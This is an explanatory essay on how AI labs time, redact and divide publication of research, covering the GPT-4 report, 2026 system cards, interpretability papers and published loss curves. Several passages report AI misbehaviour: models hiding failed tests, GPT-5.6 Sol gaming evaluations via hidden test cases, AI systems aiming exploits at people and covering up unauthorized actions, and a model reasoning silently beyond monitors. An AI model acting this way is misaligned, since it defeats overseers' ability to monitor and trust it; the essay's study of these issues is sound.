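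Many of these publications come from medicine, whereas a lab can study its own model before launch, so its papers may start out more current. Gabashvili also points out that a newer model doesn't invalidate an earlier finding. A model's exact rate of hiding failures may be out of date within months, while an explanation of why training produces the habit could remain useful for years. A check may need adjusting for each new model, so it falls between the two. The lab should therefore first publish whatever will go out of date soonest, provided it gives followers little help.

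A field can also change more during a delay than the number of months suggests. If training methods are changing as fast as OpenAI's base models have recently improved, a warning held back for six months could come out after the period when it would have been most useful.

### What should end a delay

A fixed publication date is the easiest rule to check. Authors can plan around it, and colleagues will notice if managers ignore it. But if a rival publishes the method in the second month of a six-month embargo, the remaining four months delay the paper's safety findings without slowing competitors down.

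A lab could instead publish a method once it is using a better one internally. Google adopted a related rule in 2023, letting researchers publish only after the company had had a chance to build their findings into its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays a Washington Post report. Waiting for a successor protects the leader's newest method, but a follower two generations behind may still gain a lot from the old one. Oddly, a lab that waits for a successor never has to publish if it stops capability research to work on safety, because it never develops one.

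Wasil and colleagues suggest "responsive release", in which a lab publishes when a rival does. This gives followers little that they couldn't already read elsewhere, but it fails if the rival has the method and keeps quiet. Two labs could then withhold the same safety finding indefinitely, each waiting for the other, so this rule also needs a deadline.

The remaining option is to wait until a safety measure is ready, as in the responsible disclosure of security flaws. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study a similar delay, in which defenders get early access to AI models that can help both attackers and defenders. The best length for this head start balances the protection defenders gain against what everyone else loses by waiting.

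A head start works only if the defenders finish in time. Commey calculates the chance that they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need an average of *a* months, attackers need *b*, and the head start lasts *w*, the chance is

(1/*a*) / (1/*a* + 1/*b*) × (1 − e^(−(1/*a* + 1/*b*)*w*)).

Suppose the long-project lab privately gives its check to a less careful rival's safety team three months before publishing everything. The rival would need four months on average to find the training method on its own. If its safety team needs one month on average to start using the check, the team has a 78% chance of doing so before the rival has the method. If the team needs four months on average, the chance is 39%. Even an unlimited head start would raise that only to 50%, so helping the safety team work faster could do more.

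A lab should probably publish most papers when a rival publishes similar work, or on a fixed date if that comes first. It could publish earlier if it no longer needs the method. If a safety measure isn't ready by the fixed date, reviewers could extend the delay once and record what work remains.

### Deciding that the lead is secure

A lab may want to wait until its lead is secure. That could mean that followers are far behind, that they lack the chips to use the method, or that the lead would still be long enough after publication. The last definition is the most useful because it accounts for how much the paper would help rivals. Suppose a lab is five months ahead of its nearest rival, the paper would save that rival 2.1 months, and the lab wants two months for safety work before its next release. The lab would still be 2.9 months ahead after publishing, so it could publish without waiting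 longer.

However, the lab may not know that it is five months ahead, because it can test the models its rivals have released but not the ones they are still developing. OpenAI's recent figures did include an unreleased internal model, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. But the test data came from OpenAI's own code, so a rival would probably struggle to compare its own models exactly.

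A company also has a financial reason never to consider its lead secure. Commey notes that keeping control of a model protects revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, and keeping a training method secret can also protect revenue without improving safety. If a lab uses this condition at all, it should write down the required lead in advance, name who will measure it, and set a date on which the paper comes out if they can't agree on whether the lab has reached that lead.

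### Publishing the parts on different dates

The lab doesn't have to choose one date for the whole paper. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a form of delayed release in which researchers say immediately that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or protections exist. For the long-project paper, the schedule might look like this:

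| Part | When to publish | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that training on long tasks can teach a model to hide failed tests | At once | Whether it reveals how capable the new model is |
| The check, demonstrated on an older model | At once | Whether other labs can use it without the new training method |
| Results from the new model | When the model launches | Whether the results reveal training details that users couldn't infer |
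| Training method | When a rival publishes it, or after nine months | Whether the lab has already replaced it |

A lab that publishes its findings in parts should write the early parts as a paper that people can use without the rest. Another lab needs to know what kind of training led the model to hide things, how often the check for hiding misses it, and how often the check raises a false alarm. If the first lab leaves these details until the final part, other labs get the warning on time but have to wait for the information that would help them.

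Even a careful warning may help followers find the method. Suppose they learn from it that training on long projects is worth trying, and this cuts their average time to find the method from four months to three. Delaying publication of the method by nine months then sets them back 2.9 months instead of 3.6, so the warning shortens the setback by about three weeks. In exchange, the three labs in the earlier example avoid a combined 19 months of training without the warning. The lab can't be sure of any of these figures, but that reduction would have to be much larger to justify withholding the warning.

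Another risk is that the later parts never appear. The authors may move to another project, or the company may find new reasons to keep the method private. Navaie proposes that the lab publish a log entry listing the kinds of material it has withheld, the date it will reconsider, and the names of those who approved the decision. Anyone could challenge a restriction that continued past that date. A new committee would then review it, and at least half its members would have had no part in the original decision.

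## Leaving the recipe out of a technical report

A lab that redacts a document can publish the rest immediately, without having to decide when to release the missing details. OpenAI did this in March 2023 with its GPT-4 technical report. Almost none of the report's 98 pages covered how to build the model.

### What OpenAI cut and what it left in

OpenAI listed what it was withholding in one sentence near the start of its GPT-4 report: the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset, the training method, "or similar". A competent rival would have guessed most of what the report did disclose, which was that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token, that its data came from public and licensed sources, and that it was then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

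The section on forecasting was more useful to rivals. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted a curve of the form

*L* = *aCᵇ* + *c*,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation, *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation a lab used, and *b* is a negative number that sets how quickly the rest shrinks. It made this prediction shortly after the run began. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of a set of short programming problems. The forecasts were very accurate except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

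Researchers already knew that loss follows curves like this, but rivals now had evidence that small runs could forecast a practical skill in a much larger model. If a full run costs $100 million, one with a ten-thousandth of the computation costs about $10,000, so a lab can test its plans cheaply before committing to them. OpenAI withheld the methods that made its training so predictable across model sizes, and a rival would have had to work them out to make equally good forecasts.

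OpenAI also explained how it had taught GPT-4 when to refuse a request, in enough detail that another lab could build something similar. A second copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as containing disallowed content. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

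OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. There seems to be no public record of whether it did. The company gave some academic institutions access to its systems, but that is different from sharing technical details. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 entry in its transparency index, still gave the company zero for disclosing the size of its dataset. OpenAI may have shared the details confidentially, which wouldn't have changed that score.

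### Competition, safety or lawsuits

In the report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, was more candid in interviews. The day after the launch, Fortune quoted him as saying that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy its work quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm.

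Sutskever gave a similar answer to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, and added that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness in its early years. Vincent also asked about a possible third motive, avoiding lawsuits. Artists and a photo agency were suing companies that had trained image generators on their work, and a lab that describes its dataset may help someone sue it. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's size. He didn't answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data.

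Most labs are less forthcoming about their motives, so outsiders have to infer them from what the labs cut. A lab worried mainly about misuse has little reason to hide how many chips it used, because few criminals could afford to train a copy of GPT-4. Competition therefore explains OpenAI's cuts better than concern about misuse does. The racing argument explains them equally well, because a lab that fears a close race wants to slow the same followers as a lab protecting its sales, and would cut the same details.

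Whether a lab shares the missing details privately is also evidence of why it left them out. A lab that left them out for safety reasons loses little by showing them in confidence to a regulator or to safety researchers who have no model to sell, while a lab with commercial reasons gains little from this and risks a leak. If the lab names the people who received the details, that is some evidence that safety mattered to it. A claim that an unnamed "third party" saw them at an unspecified date is very weak evidence.

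OpenAI seems never to have released the details of how it trained GPT-4, although followers now have a better recipe to copy. DeepSeek (2026) has published the weights of its DeepSeek-V4 models along with a long account of how it trained them. The larger model's base version scored 90.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%. Neither competition nor racing therefore gives OpenAI much reason to keep the old details private. It might still do so because of legal risk or a reluctance to set a precedent, or because nobody at the company thought releasing them was worth the trouble.

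### What the labs disclosed in 2026

Closed labs now describe their models mainly in system cards and model cards, which accompany a release and deal largely with safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two short paragraphs on training, one about the data and one explaining that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, with less than a page on training. When the next version came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his notes on the training section "The Usual Model Training Summary". Anthropic also publishes risk reports with passages removed.

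In 2023 OpenAI at least listed the kinds of detail it was leaving out. Neither company does this in these training sections, so readers have to notice the gaps themselves.

European law has made companies disclose a little more. Those that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens, the form's top band, which would cover 11 trillion tokens as well as 500 trillion. Its other answers are more informative. Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, and OpenAI generated some of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The company collected web pages until about May 2026 but acquired some data as late as August 6, four weeks before the launch, which suggests that the last stages of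 training used newer material.

Anthropic and Google have filed summaries too. AIAL, a Dublin research group that grades these summaries, gave a C to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its open-weight Gemma 4 models. Google lost marks mainly for giving general answers where the form asks for detail.

Labs also disclose technical details in their marketing. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. It had disclosed nothing about the hardware used for GPT-4. The newer figure probably impresses customers and investors, but rivals can't calculate the total computation from it without knowing the type of chip and how long training took.

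In the table, Google's entry is a model for robots, described by Google DeepMind (2026).

| Developer and model | Size and architecture | Training data | Method and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Kinds of source, very wide size bands, dates, some of the models that generated data | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; more than 100,000 chips |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Not given | Kinds of source; knowledge up to June 2026 | Post-training towards the values in its published constitution |
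| Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Starts from Gemini 3.5 Flash; refers readers to that model's card | Gemini 3.5 data plus tasks about the physical world | Google's own chips and software |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open weights) | 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion in use for each token; 61 layers | 33 trillion tokens, in broad categories | Learning rates, batch sizes and post-training steps |

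DeepSeek gives far more detail than the others, including a learning rate that peaks at 0.0002 and ends at a tenth of that. But even DeepSeek describes its data only in general terms, without naming the datasets or giving their proportions.

Some companies that keep their weights private still disclose a model's size. Microsoft disclosed that its MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion weights and trained on more than 33 trillion tokens, according to The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Microsoft kept the full list of datasets private. It compared the model to one of Anthropic's mid-range models, so it had less of a lead to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

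### Redacting line by line

A reviewer can improve on cutting whole subjects by scoring each detail in the draft on how much it would help a rival catch up and how much readers concerned with safety need it. The lab then cuts the details that score high on the first and low on the second. Ideally, different people give the two scores, because the team that built the model may consider every detail valuable.

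For the long-project paper, the marks might look like this:

| Detail | Use to a follower | Use to a safety reader | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | High | Low | Cut |
| How the lab produces thousands of practice projects | High | Low | Cut |
| What the grader rewards | High | High | Describe in general terms, or share privately |
| When the model began to hide failed tests | Low | High | Keep, as a fraction of the run |
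| How often the check misses hidden failures | Low | High | Keep |
| Programming languages in the projects | Low | Low | Keep |

The lab leaves details that are low on both counts in the paper, because cutting them would gain it nothing and make the paper harder to follow and check.

Reviewers shouldn't judge a detail's importance by its length. While training its V4 models, DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in the loss. One of its two remedies was to cap certain values inside the network at 10, a technique for which it cites a 2025 OpenAI publication. The technique takes one line to describe and is almost useless to readers interested in safety, but it helped a competitor stabilise a very large training run.

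Deciding whether to withhold details of training data is harder because they can help both rivals and people trying to judge a model's risks. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the software company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people can't tell where GPT-4 will fail without knowing what OpenAI trained it on. He compared the model to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. OpenAI could have answered part of this objection by describing the gaps in its data, such as languages or subjects with little coverage, while keeping its sources and filtering methods private.

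After the reviewer makes cuts, the lab should mark each one in the text and briefly say what is missing. Readers will then know the description is incomplete and can ask for the missing details.

### What readers can still work out

The lab should then give the redacted draft to a colleague who knows the field but not the project, and ask them to estimate everything the lab cut, using the draft and anything public about the product.

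Charts often reveal more than they seem to. On its forecasting charts, OpenAI hid the amount of computation by setting GPT-4's to 1 and showing the smaller models as fractions of it. Suppose GPT-4 used *C*₀ and a smaller model used a fraction *x* of that, so that *C* = *C*₀*x*. The equation becomes

*L* = (*aC*₀ᵇ)*xᵇ* + *c*.

The new scale changes the number in front, but *b* and *c* stay the same, and a reader can estimate both from the points on the chart. If *b* were −0.1, ten times as much computation would remove 21% of the loss above *c*. A rival could use that to decide whether more chips are worth buying. If it also learned how much computation any one of the small models had used, it could work out GPT-4's. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so rivals couldn't compare the chart directly with their own models' results.

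A product's speed gives clues about the model's size. To produce a token, the chips normally have to read every weight the model uses for that token. If they can read *B* bytes a second, each weight takes up *w* bytes, and one user receives *s* tokens a second, the model can use at most *B*/(*sw*) weights per token. With chips that read 32 trillion bytes a second, one byte per weight and 80 tokens a second, the limit is 400 billion.

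But an outsider has to guess *B* and *w*, and some systems avoid the limit by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. Companies can also run the same model at different speeds. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), customers can pay twice the normal price for a mode up to 2.5 times as fast. A rival that didn't know which mode it was measuring could misjudge the model's size by the same factor. The new models are also up to 30% faster than the previous version and cost less, which could be due to a smaller model, better chips, better software or a lower profit margin.

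Outsiders can infer a little more from prices within a family of models. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to The Batch. If its margins on the two were similar, Luna would cost about a fifth as much to run, though it might not be a fifth of the size. OpenAI may also have accepted a thinner margin to attract customers.

A report's list of contributors can help rivals. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI credited 36 people with work on the pretraining data and 15 with work on optimisation and architecture. It also named the people who led work on long texts and on the reward model. Rivals could see roughly where the effort had gone and whom they might try to hire. Citations can also help them by showing which outside methods a team found useful.

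Staff can also give away details in interviews. Around GPT-4's launch, Jakub Pachocki told Kahn that the model's greater size and larger dataset seemed to be part of the reason it was more accurate. Rivals learned that both had grown, although OpenAI had withheld the figures. A lab that reviews only its technical report would miss such disclosures.

If the colleague recovers a detail easily, cutting it doesn't slow rivals much, and other readers still have to do without it or trust a guess. The lab should either restore the detail or remove the clue that revealed it. It can't remove a clue like the model's speed without making the product worse, so it will sometimes have to accept that rivals can estimate the model's size.

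### Results that nobody can reproduce

The main scientific objection to these reports is that other researchers can't repeat the work or learn why one model is better than another. When OpenAI published GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4%, the best language model from another developer had scored 70.7%. Without knowing the model's size, training data and training computation, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from a bigger budget.

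Readers also had to trust OpenAI's test scores. The company checked whether GPT-4 had seen any exam questions during training, tested it again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores for each exam. It also found that it had accidentally trained the model on part of a well-known set of tests, so it left that set out of its results. These checks were responsible, but outsiders couldn't repeat them without the training data. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes for a model's faults without knowing how its developer had built it.

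Publishing methods can also help the developer. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why its fixes for unstable training work, and that it published them so others could investigate.

Labs can reply that outsiders can test a model without its recipe. The Batch reports that METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol can work by itself. The model took so many shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, that the result was 11.3 hours if METR counted these as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR could discover this problem from the model's behaviour. But another lab that wanted to avoid it would also need to know which part of the training had encouraged the shortcuts, which is hard to learn by testing the finished model.

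Hardly anyone could afford to reproduce a frontier model at full size, which is a further defence of leaving out the recipe. But university researchers could still learn a good deal by trying the same methods on a small scale if, as OpenAI's own forecasts suggest, runs with a ten-thousandth of the computation can predict how a large model will perform.

Even a rich lab couldn't repeat DeepSeek's work exactly without its data. Researchers can still download the weights and check the scores themselves, so access to a model helps them make comparisons more than the recipe would, though the recipe would better explain the results. A closed lab could offer some of both benefits by publishing the complete recipe and results for a small model and keeping its largest one private. It would first have to check that the recipe doesn't work just as well at full size, because if it did, a rival with enough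 chips could scale it up.

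## Publishing safety findings while keeping capability methods private

A lab can avoid some of this line-by-line cutting by deciding in advance which kinds of research it will publish. Anthropic described such a policy in March 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of its strategy that divided its research into three types:

- *Capabilities* research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for instance by making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning.
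- *Alignment capabilities* research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
- *Alignment science* examines whether those ways of training really work, and includes *interpretability*, research on what happens inside a model.

Anthropic generally kept its capabilities research private and published the rest, but the boundary was unclear from the start. Training a model on people's preferences between answers counts as alignment capabilities research, but it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had kept its first Claude model for safety research in 2022 instead of releasing it, and that much of what made Claude good probably came from this kind of training. The reader suggested that if the model needed that much caution, some alignment methods might need it too.

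In 2026 Anthropic's behaviour still largely matches the policy. It publishes a lot of alignment research but says very little about how it trains its models. Anthropic was originally secretive because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. That reason looks weaker if Zarkesh is right that the company later came to favour self-improving AI. Competition probably explains more of the secrecy now than it did at first.

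The company has also become more open about how capable its models are. In *Core Views* it promised to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it didn't publish the research behind them. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures for three unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Rivals can now see roughly how capable Anthropic's internal models are, but not how it built them.

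### Looking inside a model

Much of the safety research Anthropic publishes is on interpretability. A language model contains many simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every token the model reads, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) described the aim as breaking a network into parts that people can understand more easily than the whole. Neurons were the obvious parts to choose, but the company's researchers considered them a poor choice, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a mixture of "features". If *x* is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder looks for

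*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each *f* is a number, zero or greater, that sets how strongly its pattern is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately and penalises it for the total of the *f*s, so it learns to use only a few features at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a short introduction for general readers, gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples.

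The model in the 2023 paper was a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, too small to have commercial value, so Anthropic could describe it freely. In May 2024 the company applied the same technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. Anthropic found features for millions of concepts. According to a commenter on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a post about the work, readers could browse 1,000 features chosen at random from each run, which gives a fairer impression than a few of the best examples would. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, which kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. But the company kept Claude's weights, size and architecture private, so nobody else could train an autoencoder on the same model and see whether the same features appeared.

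In November 2026 Anthropic published two papers that went back to studying individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

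| Study | Model | What Anthropic explained | What readers still didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, 2023 | Transformer with one layer of 512 neurons | The model and the method | Whether the method would work on large models |
| Autoencoders, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | The method and a random sample of features | The model's weights, size, architecture and training data |
| Neurons, November 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The method and the findings | Whether the findings hold for Claude |

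Only the 2024 study required Anthropic to hide much. The neuron papers revealed almost nothing about Claude because Anthropic's researchers studied other companies' models. Using those models makes the papers easy to check, but readers learn nothing definite from them about the models Anthropic sells.

### What outsiders did with the methods

Other researchers adopted sparse autoencoders quickly. In a comment on *Towards Monosemanticity*, one called the technique among the field's most important developments of the past year or so and gave the paper much of the credit. In 2024 Google DeepMind released hundreds of autoencoders trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models, so other researchers did not have to train their own. In 2025 Anthropic itself released code that lets people trace an open model's *circuits*, the chains of features through which it arrives at an answer.

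Outsiders then began to question whether they needed autoencoders at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation took no more neurons than autoencoder features. They built a tool that traces circuits directly through the neurons.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire posed a bigger challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had once accepted the standard view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That view rested partly on InceptionV1, an older image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

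Cammarata's colleagues followed with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They published an atlas of neurons and tested how many of them a model needs. In one open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons available for each token in each layer. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

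Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models, because the Goodfire figure came from only one. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also needed more neurons for each token, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone trying to follow a large model's reasoning neuron by neuron would therefore have more neurons to examine.

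Outsiders took up Anthropic's interpretability technique, built tools with it, found reasons to doubt it and checked one another's alternatives, sometimes within weeks, all without knowing how Anthropic trains Claude. This is good evidence that an interpretability method can keep its safety value when the lab that invented it hides its capability methods. However, if neurons were readable all along, the 2023 paper may have sent much of the field in the wrong direction for years. Anthropic's own researchers believed the paper too, though, and if they had kept it private, fewer people could have shown them a better approach.

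Other labs can use some of the results right away. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in open-weight models. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. Shone and Dunlap also tested published methods of "unlearning", which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and concluded that most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This may be the most useful result for other developers, and those who rely on one of these methods can learn about the problem without learning anything about Claude.

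All of this depended on other companies releasing model weights, as Meta did with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and Google with Gemma. If those companies stopped, a closed lab could still publish its interpretability methods, but outsiders would have no recent models to try them on.

### Findings about Claude itself

Outsiders can't be sure that what they learn from open models applies to the most capable closed ones. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but regretted that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to lab models whose architectures aren't public. They thought at least some of it would probably transfer, perhaps until labs adopt a very different kind of network. The largest model inneratom-ai tested had 35 billion weights, and frontier models are probably many times bigger. But Cammarata writes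 that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, so size alone may not be the obstacle.

The question matters more now because Anthropic's interpretability team is moving towards research on the company's own models. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

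The reasons include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems aimed exploits at real people and computers or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People investigating these incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This matters for safety because a company that monitors a model by reading its written reasoning will miss whatever the model works out silently. People with access to a closed model can test some claims about its behaviour, for instance by giving it hard problems and telling it not to show its working, but they can't check explanations of why it did something because they can't read its activations. As the team does more of its research on Claude, other researchers will be able to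 reproduce less of it.

### Publishing capability figures for safety

OpenAI has done the reverse and published information about capabilities for the sake of safety. On 22 November 2026 it released the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for all *N* tokens in a test set gives the loss:

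*L* = −(1/*N*)(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's test set came from its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-4o scored 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. For a score of *L*, e^(−*L*) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token, which is about 40%, 47% and 48% for these three models.

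Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that labs agree on limits based partly on loss. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He disclosed none of the methods behind the improvement.

#### What rivals learned

Besides revealing OpenAI's position, the chart gave well-funded rivals a reason to spend more on pretraining, much as GPT-3's results were a reason to build larger models. Many people had wondered whether pretraining was running out of room to improve, and Raschka welcomed the chart as evidence from a closed lab that it wasn't. The figures also show where OpenAI's earlier progress came from. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the improvement in that period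 came from post-training and reasoning.

Still, much of this may already have been public. When describing a model code-named Spud, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had talked publicly about the backlog that gw thinks explains the jump in early 2026. A rival that had followed such remarks would have learned little from the chart except the exact numbers.

#### What everyone else learned

Outsiders used the figures within days. Cotra and Denain found an acceleration of about sevenfold, but the factor ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, 机器之心 reports, and general capability scores show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR staff hypothesized in a later note that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while answering, which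 could raise test scores even when loss hardly changes.

More data would help settle what the acceleration means, which METR's analysis also discusses. Some readers worried that OpenAI hadn't corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which would alter the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI could answer most of these doubts by describing the test more fully, which would give rivals almost no help. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against the computation used in training. That plot would reveal more to rivals, who could use it to compare the efficiency of OpenAI's methods with their own.

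Vladimir Ivanov tested the proposal on open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose base models were equally good, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, since labs would keep improving everything after pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that closed models do behave this way, but he was able to test the idea eight days after OpenAI published it.

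#### Anthropic's reply

Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's. The loss on Anthropic's curve fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the company's best internal model. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the companies used different test sets.

He doubts that loss would work as a limit, partly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. He also thinks a lab could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, because customers don't pay for low loss.

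Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He supports this by comparing four recent Claude models in automated tests for misaligned behaviour. The scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better. Outsiders can't investigate this because they don't know how else the four models differ. Policymakers should give the result little weight until someone independent has examined it, especially as it favours a kind of training that Anthropic wants to continue.

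Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made another disclosure that week that was easier to use. He revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. Laws in California and New York use that number to decide which models count as frontier models, so legislators needed to know that some of the most capable models fall below it. The disclosure could also encourage a lab that is trying to catch up and had assumed it needed more chips. Kaplan cautions that labs still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning, so that lab might still have too few chips.

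### Sorting findings

In these cases, a lab can decide better whether to publish a finding by considering what a rival could build with it and how others could use it to make AI safer. The paper's subject is a poor guide, because OpenAI could publish a model's loss, which measures capability, without revealing how to train the model, while a safety paper may reveal training methods.

| Finding | Decision | What to release |
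|---|---|---|
| A safety technique that works on open models | Publish | The method, code and results |
| A flaw in a safety method that other labs use | Publish | The tests and the evidence, after warning labs that rely on it |
| A safety finding from inside a closed model | Publish in part | The finding, the procedure, and the same test on an open model |
| Loss over time | Publish in part | The values, the size of the test set and how the models split text |
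| Training computation that affects a legal threshold | Publish in part | Which side of the threshold each model falls on |
| A better way to choose training data | Keep | Nothing until rivals have found it |

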